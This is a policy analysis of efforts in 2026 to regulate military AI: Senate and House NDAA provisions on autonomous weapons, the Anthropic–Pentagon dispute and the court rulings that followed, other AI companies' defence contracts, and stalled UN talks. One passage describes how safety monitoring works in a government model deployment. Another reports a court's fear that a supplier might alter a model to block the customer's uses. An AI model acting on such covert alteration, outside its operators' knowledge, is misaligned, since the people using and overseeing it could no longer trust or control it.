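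A provision is safest when the committee chair puts it in the first draft, because opponents then need a majority to remove it. It is most likely to be dropped during negotiations between the chambers, especially if only one chamber drafted it. The other chamber's negotiators can ask for its removal in exchange for something else, and no recorded vote will show who asked. Unrelated disputes can also hold up the whole bill. According to MeriTalk's *NDAA FY 2027 Negotiations Delayed Due to Continued Disputes*, the House rejected its first plan for debate because 13 Republicans wanted voter-identification rules tied more firmly to the defence bill.

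### The ban on AI-initiated nuclear launch

The proposal to forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons has been through several rounds of bargaining in Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces it to 2023, when three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Representative Ken Buck, sought a ban. Congress did not pass their bill. In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, it adopted a milder statement of policy, which tells officials what Congress wants but forbids nothing and carries no penalty. The statement says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

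In June 2026 the Senate committee turned the idea into a draft prohibition on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". About a week earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill that would also have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left the targeting ban out of its draft.

A ban on using AI in launch decisions would change almost nothing for the armed forces, because it applies only to the final decision, which Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed to leave to people. A ban on using AI in targeting would affect the staffs who match weapons to silos and bases. AI could be useful for that work, so this wider ban might deprive the armed forces of a tool they want.

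These two proposals are weak evidence that Congress forbids only what nobody plans to do, because the launch ban also had sponsors from both parties and three years of attention, while the committee had only days to consider Gillibrand's proposal. A ban on something nobody plans to do can still be useful. It is easier to forbid a practice before any office has a budget for it, and the launch ban would bind later presidents, whose plans may be different. But it would do little about false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, because a president could still decide on the basis of an AI system's mistaken warning. It might even permit an American copy of the Soviet Perimeter system, because a few officers in a bunker made the final decision in that system.

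### What the Senate committee approved

The committee's framework starts from the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the framework also requires that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation, and that a fail-safe allow manual control. The system must give its controllers adequate data and record the data and logic it uses to select targets. An inspector could check for most of these features, although "adequate" is as vague as "appropriate".

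The records could matter most after a strike like the one at Minab, where the software's role is still unclear. The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its usefulness would depend on how the Pentagon treats people who report them.

Much of the committee's text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill shows how much can change when drafters convert a directive into law. For a weapon like the drone that hunts air-defence trucks, it would replace the directive's three approvals at each stage with one, from the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office promotes new technology. That official would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding the drone, and the under secretary for policy would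 lose his say. If the committee's text codifies the existing process, as the Arms Control Association describes it, the committee presumably restored the other approvals.

Coons and Reed are stricter than the Pentagon in another respect. An approval would expire after three years, so the drone's could not last unnoticed through several generations of software. Weapons already approved or exempted under the Pentagon's directive would also have to go through the new review. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved, and the bill doesn't define how similar it must be.

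The biggest change would extend the reviews beyond weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability". On its face, this would include programs that recommend targets, which the directive leaves out. But the exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a targeting program on a headquarters computer is one of these.

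The bill's risk levels raise a similar doubt. A weapon is in the higher of two levels if its failure would endanger human life. An AI capability is in the higher level if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out a mission. A program that sometimes recommended the wrong house as a target might meet neither condition. Even if it were in the higher level, the only extra duty would be a privacy assessment, since the review requirements are the same for both levels.

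Air-defence weapons like Patriot would remain exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. Coons and Reed would also let the secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This is a concession to defenders of automation, who argue that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a tired operator. In a conflict, the under secretary could also waive the updated legal review for more than a year, with no upper limit. The directive's own waiver appears to leave the duty to conduct a legal review in place.

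The operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that designers did not anticipate. The bill's testing section does not protect that office from the proposed staff cuts.

### The rival bills and the price of agreement

Coons and Reed were competing with several colleagues, most of them Democrats.

| Proposal | Main feature | What became of it |
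|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, 2 June | Would ban AI from nuclear targeting | The committee left the targeting ban out |
| Kelly and Subramanyam, 4 June | Human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons | The committee took in substantial portions |
| Coons and Reed, 8 June | Reviews, testing and prohibitions for weapons and AI | The committee largely followed it |
| Schiff, 8 June | Design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Remained a separate bill |
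| Slotkin | More specific limits on domestic surveillance than the committee's | Remained a separate bill |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, 17 July | Human oversight of lethal AI, and a check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source | Came too late for committee drafting |

The bills differ in scope. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* concerns autonomous weapons, while Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* also covers semi-autonomous ones, which fall under the widest exemption from the Pentagon's senior review. Gillibrand's bill defines autonomous weapons in much the same way as the Pentagon does, so she disagreed with the committee about which uses to forbid, not how to define the weapons.

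The House bill has a Republican sponsor, Tom Barrett, and the most concrete requirement of all the proposals. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry was a non-AI source and would have confirmed the mistake. The bill also demands "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", but because of the "or", a supervisor on the loop would probably be enough.

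Republicans controlled the Senate committee, so no AI provision could enter its first draft without their consent. The provision they accepted begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI to the extent practicable, with rigorous human oversight. In the Arms Control Association's reading, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that other parts of the bill authorise a new command for autonomous systems and order a department-wide system for using AI agents.

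Coons and Reed wrote the "maximize" clause into their own bill before the committee took it up, so it was not necessarily a concession to Republicans. In their summary of the bill, *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), they promised to maximise AI "to the fullest extent practicable", which goes slightly further than the bill. They may have anticipated Republican demands, or they may have wanted more military AI with better safeguards. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), they spoke of guiding the "rapid adoption" of AI and also criticised the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that set limits. The committee drafted behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell which concessions anyone asked for.

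An official could cite the clause's duty of human oversight to delay a system for more tests, and a programme manager could cite the same sentence to justify fielding it. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, the human rights advocates Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### Caught in the fight over Iran

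Kelly voted against the bill that contained his own provision. He objected to its cost of $1.15 trillion and to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Other Democrats reasoned the same way on the Senate floor in July. Thune complained that "every single one" of them had blocked debate, which would include Coons and Reed. They wanted human control of AI, but they cared more about ending the war and limiting the budget, and the defence bill was their best means of pressure.

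Blocking debate also kept the full Senate from voting on the AI rules. Since September, staff have been negotiating a compromise between a bill that the House passed and one that only a Senate committee has approved. Both bills address AI incidents, and the House wants a programme to track and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities. The House committee also proposed a framework for deploying AI models quickly (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). News accounts of the House bill mention no counterpart to the Senate bill's rules on human judgement.

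On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published two weeks later, forecast that the Big Four would hold their first meeting the following week. It lists the budget total, Iran and the Pentagon's right to repair its own equipment among the major disputes, but not the AI weapons rules. Negotiators may have settled those rules early, found them too minor to fight over, or dropped them.

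The bill then became part of a larger bargain. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Democrats wanted any extension to bar money for offensive operations against Iran. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December Thune took a procedural step that would let the Senate pass the funding, the NDAA and other measures together. He said the NDAA had "come together" and that a text might appear that weekend. As of that day, no one had publicly reported whether the NDAA included the AI provisions.

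Some lawmakers feared that the NDAA would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Trump can also influence the text without vetoing it. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, ruled out any Iran restriction that the president opposed. A Republican negotiator could likewise rule out AI restrictions that the president opposes, citing the White House's June memorandum.

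If the NDAA does not become law by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Congress has to start again. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate committee and could put his rules in the first draft. He would still need Republican votes, because Democrats and their allies had at least 55 Senate seats and 255 House seats by mid-November, while ending debate takes 60 senators and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Starting again would also give the Pentagon most of another year to change its directive without a statute preventing it.

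### What Congress can do if the Pentagon disagrees

Even if the rules become law, a defence secretary could read "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean that a person need only switch on a hundred drones, without supervising them afterwards. Members of Congress who disagree can demand information, question officials in public, or withhold money.

Coons and Reed's bill would require a yearly report to the defence committees until 2037. The report should make breaches easier to detect, but the Pentagon would write it, and the bill requires only that it cover "the administration of this section". A few pages of general assurances might satisfy that. It would be much harder for them to satisfy a requirement for yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers.

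Hearings work best when the majority wants them. In November Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, promised more public testimony from senior officials and a restored subcommittee for investigations. Smith had already accused the Army's leader at a hearing of breaking the law on civilian harm, but that did not revive the programme. A hearing can embarrass an official, but his boss may approve of what he did. Todd Harrison, a budget expert quoted by Rosenberg and Rainey, says Hegseth has refused to engage with lawmakers on the Iran war.

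The remaining source of leverage is money, which the Senate committee already uses in small amounts. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes two limits on travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Coons and Reed would make responsible for reviewing weapons. Another section withholds money until the Pentagon reports on and revises how it buys software.

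Such penalties are easy to impose because they hurt nobody in the field. For the same reason, a secretary who cared about a weapon would probably give up some trips to keep it. A threat to withhold money for the weapon itself would be serious, but committee members know they would be accused of leaving soldiers defenceless if they carried it out in wartime.

A ban on spending also depends on how the executive branch describes its own actions. The proposed Iran deal would bar money for offensive operations. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican involved in the talks, called the limit "a fiction" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), because the administration classes all its actions against Iran as defensive. Kennedy had a reason to play down a concession his party was about to make. But the same method would work against an AI rule,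 since officials could describe a weapon as supervised, or a target as human-selected, and keep the evidence secret.

Members of Congress can get only limited help from the courts. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members could not sue over a law merely because it weakened their votes. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled that one chamber could not cancel an executive decision by itself; Congress would have to pass a law. The 30-day objection in the Coons-Reed bill could be challenged on the same grounds, since it would let a single committee block an exemption. The Pentagon might respect an objection anyway, because that committee writes next year's bill.

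### Two objections to putting the rules in law

Officials can rewrite a directive in months, while Congress may take years to correct a statute. A law that assigned reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering would depend on an office that has existed only since 2018, when Congress had the Pentagon split an older office in two. The technology changes even faster. The House bill's requirement for a "non-AI source" is clear enough today, but in a few years AI may help process almost every image and intercepted message that a commander could use as a check.

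Drafters have ways to limit this problem. Coons and Reed add "or successor" when they cite Pentagon documents, and the House sponsors would let the non-AI check lapse after five years. An expiry date makes Congress revisit the rule, but it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. Vague wording lasts longest, as with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has survived since 2012.

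Commanders object that legislators should not tell officers how to fight. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but also empowers Congress to make rules for the armed forces, so neither has sole authority over the subject. Much of the Senate framework concerns design, testing and records, which engineers and officials deal with long before a battle. A rule on verifying targets comes much closer to telling officers how to fight. If the House sponsors would accept an officer looking at the raw drone video as a non-AI source, their check might take a minute. If they meant a separate sensor or a report from the ground, a commander with a missile launcher in view for ten minutes might have to let it drive away or break the law, because the bill's reported exemption covers only missile defence.

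## When AI companies try to set limits by contract

Months before the Senate committee drafted its rules on military AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, was trying to set two limits by contract. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

A supplier can influence military procedure through the usage terms a customer accepts with its product. It can also build a limit into the product, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests, or decline to sell. Usage terms have a narrower reach than a directive, which binds every unit in the Pentagon regardless of the software it uses. They bind only the parties to the contract, cover one company's product and lapse when the customer switches to another supplier.

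Usage terms are also hard to enforce. The version of Claude for ordinary customers has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, a monitor records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic's two limits were only written promises, and it was about as unlikely to detect a breach as McNamara was to learn that the Minuteman locks were open.

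### From negotiation to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and officials had not treated them as a danger. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

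Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked anything the department was planning. By April, however, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine stated that completely autonomous systems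 might become necessary.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

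Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

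### Enforcement or retaliation

The government says these actions protect the armed forces from an unreliable supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made this case in a four-page memo. (Coons and Reed would put his office in charge of reviewing autonomous weapons.) He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation, wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions, had questioned the use of its technology during active operations, and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

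An officer could reasonably object to needing a software company's approval during a battle. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon could get an exception to one of the limits by calling the company in real time. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms. The questioning was one comment by an unnamed executive to another vendor, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into a deployed model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract language, "I think we are very close here."

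Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

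| | California district court | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early step | Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March | On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
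| Main reason | The Pentagon had no real basis for expecting sabotage and was punishing criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, whatever Anthropic's motives |
| Latest reported step | The ruling was still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the second statute does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered necessary. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training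 the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Any company that trains a model has much the same power. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Winning one of the cases was enough for the Pentagon to go on removing Claude and forbidding contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. No decision on the rehearing request had been reported by early December.

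Michael described the dispute more broadly on television on 20 November, when he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is hard to reconcile with the California record, in which Anthropic refused to give way on two uses. He may have been describing older or standard terms that the company had offered to change.

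### The clause on ending contracts

In its June memorandum, the White House gave officials a way to end contracts without calling a supplier a security risk. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other relevant agencies each decide for their own national security systems. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that have shown a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policies in the memorandum's second section. The order also covers subcontractors. Officials can terminate "for default", which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault.

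The clause does not explicitly mention usage limits. The closest policy bars companies from having "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Anthropic could argue that it has no such capability because it cannot access a model once it is deployed. A government lawyer could answer that a company able to sue over a forbidden use can prevent it. A single refusal during negotiations might not count as a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not define that term, and the official who wants to end the contract decides whether it applies.

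Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when they need a supplier for national security purposes, such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations has linked the policy on supplier control directly to the Anthropic dispute.

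### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement respected much the same principles as Anthropic's, including human responsibility for the use of force. But the terms it published allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for all lawful purposes. The terms barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the policy was.

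OpenAI argued that because its contract named the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a later, looser version would not weaken the limit. But the 2023 version requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets officials approve fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said that it would run its models from its own cloud, keep control of its technical safeguards and involve employees with security clearances. Those arrangements might restrain users more than a promise that the supplier cannot check. But they are also closer to the power to prevent use that the White House told agencies in June to eliminate. Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival taking over his customer.

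The Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies in May 2026, again without Anthropic. Hegseth's January order had made "any lawful use" the starting point for such contracts. The companies differ less than the quarrel suggests. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

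### Google leaves Maven and comes back

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018 over Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to use image-recognition software to pick out objects in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

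The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven, with Palantir and other contractors taking over the work. Palantir's Maven software now helps select targets, probably on a far larger scale than the protesters expected. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By the end of that year the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini models to its staff on GenAI.mil, the platform where Anthropic would not accept unrestricted use.

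Some Google employees still side with the protesters. Staff from Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. But a brief does not stop their employers from selling to the military. A company whose staff object can also wait for the market or its management to change, and Google's pledge lasted less than seven years.

### When a refusal still matters

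If another company will sell an equally good product, a supplier that refuses changes who gets paid and little else. Suppose four companies could each supply a good enough model, and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

so about three times in four the Pentagon would still find a seller. The companies could improve those odds by agreeing to refuse together, but competitors who do that may break antitrust law.

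A supplier has some leverage because replacing it takes time. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products. Ten days after that period ended on 1 September, officials were still planning to finish moving classified work off them by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In the meantime, the Pentagon depended on a company it had called a threat, and the military used Claude in the war with Iran. A supplier with no close rival would have more leverage. The government remains interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which suggests that it will keep talking to a blacklisted company that has something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

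The $200 million agreement was worth about a hundredth of one per cent of Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. But Anthropic told the court that the wider ban might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A contractor that sells mainly to the military could not have taken that risk, so the suppliers most deeply involved in weapons are the least able to refuse.

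But even a successful refusal would not have restricted most military uses of Claude. Claude helped Maven process targets, which is probably not autonomous warfare as long as an officer approves each strike. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its limits did not cover how much time or information the officer has when approving a strike.

### Who should decide

The strongest argument against supplier limits is that they are undemocratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of force, but nobody elected Amodei. If each company whose software is used in a strike had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to plan around private rules that could change with a new chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's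 Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that the government went far beyond choosing another supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials, who had served under both parties, told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a blacklisting. The appeal to democracy is also weaker because "any lawful use" leaves the decision to elected legislators only where they have passed a law, and the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons have not become law. Until they do, the defence secretary can change most of the limits himself.

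Amodei could speak with more authority about autonomous weapons than about surveillance. His doubts about the weapons concerned how his own product fails, which its maker may know better than the buyer. His worry about surveillance was partly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, on which a company has no special authority. Stating a product's limits does not mean taking over the buyer's decisions, just as a manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes does not run the building site. The Pentagon can reply that it tests each model before use and should be free to rely on its own results. Yet the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon worried at the hearing that Claude was "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the supplier,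 but it is at least as good a reason to keep any company's unpredictable model away from weapons that fire by themselves.

A supplier could be required to disclose what it knows about its model's failures. The Pentagon would keep the final decision but would have to record why it overrode a warning. Legislators would then need access to the warning. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

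## Why international campaigns have had limited effect on command procedures

Campaigners who cannot get a rule from the Pentagon, Congress or an AI company can ask other governments to support a treaty. A treaty would remain in force after a change of defence secretary. It would also bind any rivals that joined, which would answer the objection that restraint only helps the enemy. But the diplomats who negotiate treaties do not command troops, and a treaty must pass through six stages before it changes how an officer approves a strike.

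| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail | Autonomous weapons in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Governments agree to discuss the problem | They discuss it for years without agreeing to settle it | Under discussion since 2014 |
| Negotiation | Governments agree to write rules | One state objects or insists on a weaker mandate | Two more years of work, without the word "negotiate" |
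| Text | The rules state what forces must or must not do | Drafters choose words that permit what forces already do | Draft elements whose legal form is undecided |
| Ratification | Each state accepts the treaty | The states with the most weapons stay out | Not begun |
| National rules | Ministries write the treaty into orders, reviews and manuals | Officials declare that their existing rules are enough | No treaty to apply |
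| Training | Units practise the new procedure | Instructors lack time, money or a current text | No treaty to apply |

At least one procedure has passed from a treaty into military practice. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, and Baroness Goldie told Parliament in *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974 and has much the same procedure.

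Wording can weaken a duty before any state ratifies it. A draft text on autonomous weapons introduced its measures for preventing harm with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* called for deleting the phrase because it gave those measures less weight than the rest of the text, even though many states already have a legal duty to review weapons.

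### Talks that one state can stop

Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2012 and has more than 300 member organisations, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). The campaign wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. International talks on autonomous weapons have mostly taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposed text.

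The British foreign office minister Stephen Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, defended the rule, arguing that conclusions reached by consensus "will have the most meaningful impact". A ban that the main military powers rejected would not cover the forces that matter most. But a state that wants no agreement loses nothing by joining the talks, where it can weaken the text.

For years governments could not agree on how to define autonomy. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Christian Enemark told a House of Lords inquiry that disputes between broad and narrow definitions had often held up international talks. Britain used to call a system fully autonomous only if it could understand "higher level command intent", and nobody was building such a weapon. China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its description covered only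 weapons that nobody could switch off and that could learn to do more than their makers expected.

Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty. Washington has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI. In 2021, Reuters quoted negotiators as saying that India, Russia and the United States doubted the need for a treaty, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021).

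In 2023 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus before the next Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this committed the convention to unambitious goals for three years. The group was to meet for ten days a year, about thirty days in all.

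The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed parts of it. The experts' report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

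Those cuts removed much of the text that military procedures could use. Engineers decide during design whether an operator will have a stop control and enough information to use it. Investigators need traceability to learn whether software contributed to a strike like the one at Minab. Without these terms, a government could accept the principle of human control and not have to change operators' screens or keep records. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

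### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, start negotiations on rules. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal sessions for much of the week. States had also used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), which suggested that this was why few delegations wanted to chair the conference.

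Delegates finished early on 21 November after negotiating all night. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 on the "elaboration" of an instrument and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president told reporters some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

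Russia's obstruction was so visible that it may have hidden opposition from other states. A Brazilian diplomat said, "Some people are hiding behind Russia." According to Notizie.it, two EU diplomats told reporters that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Yet both had earlier joined 40 other states in declaring the draft rules ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In the last hours of the talks, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

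Removing Russia's veto would therefore not have guaranteed a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of one, but governments can speak in favour of a treaty without deciding how much they would give up to get it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

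| Committee vote | For | Against | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

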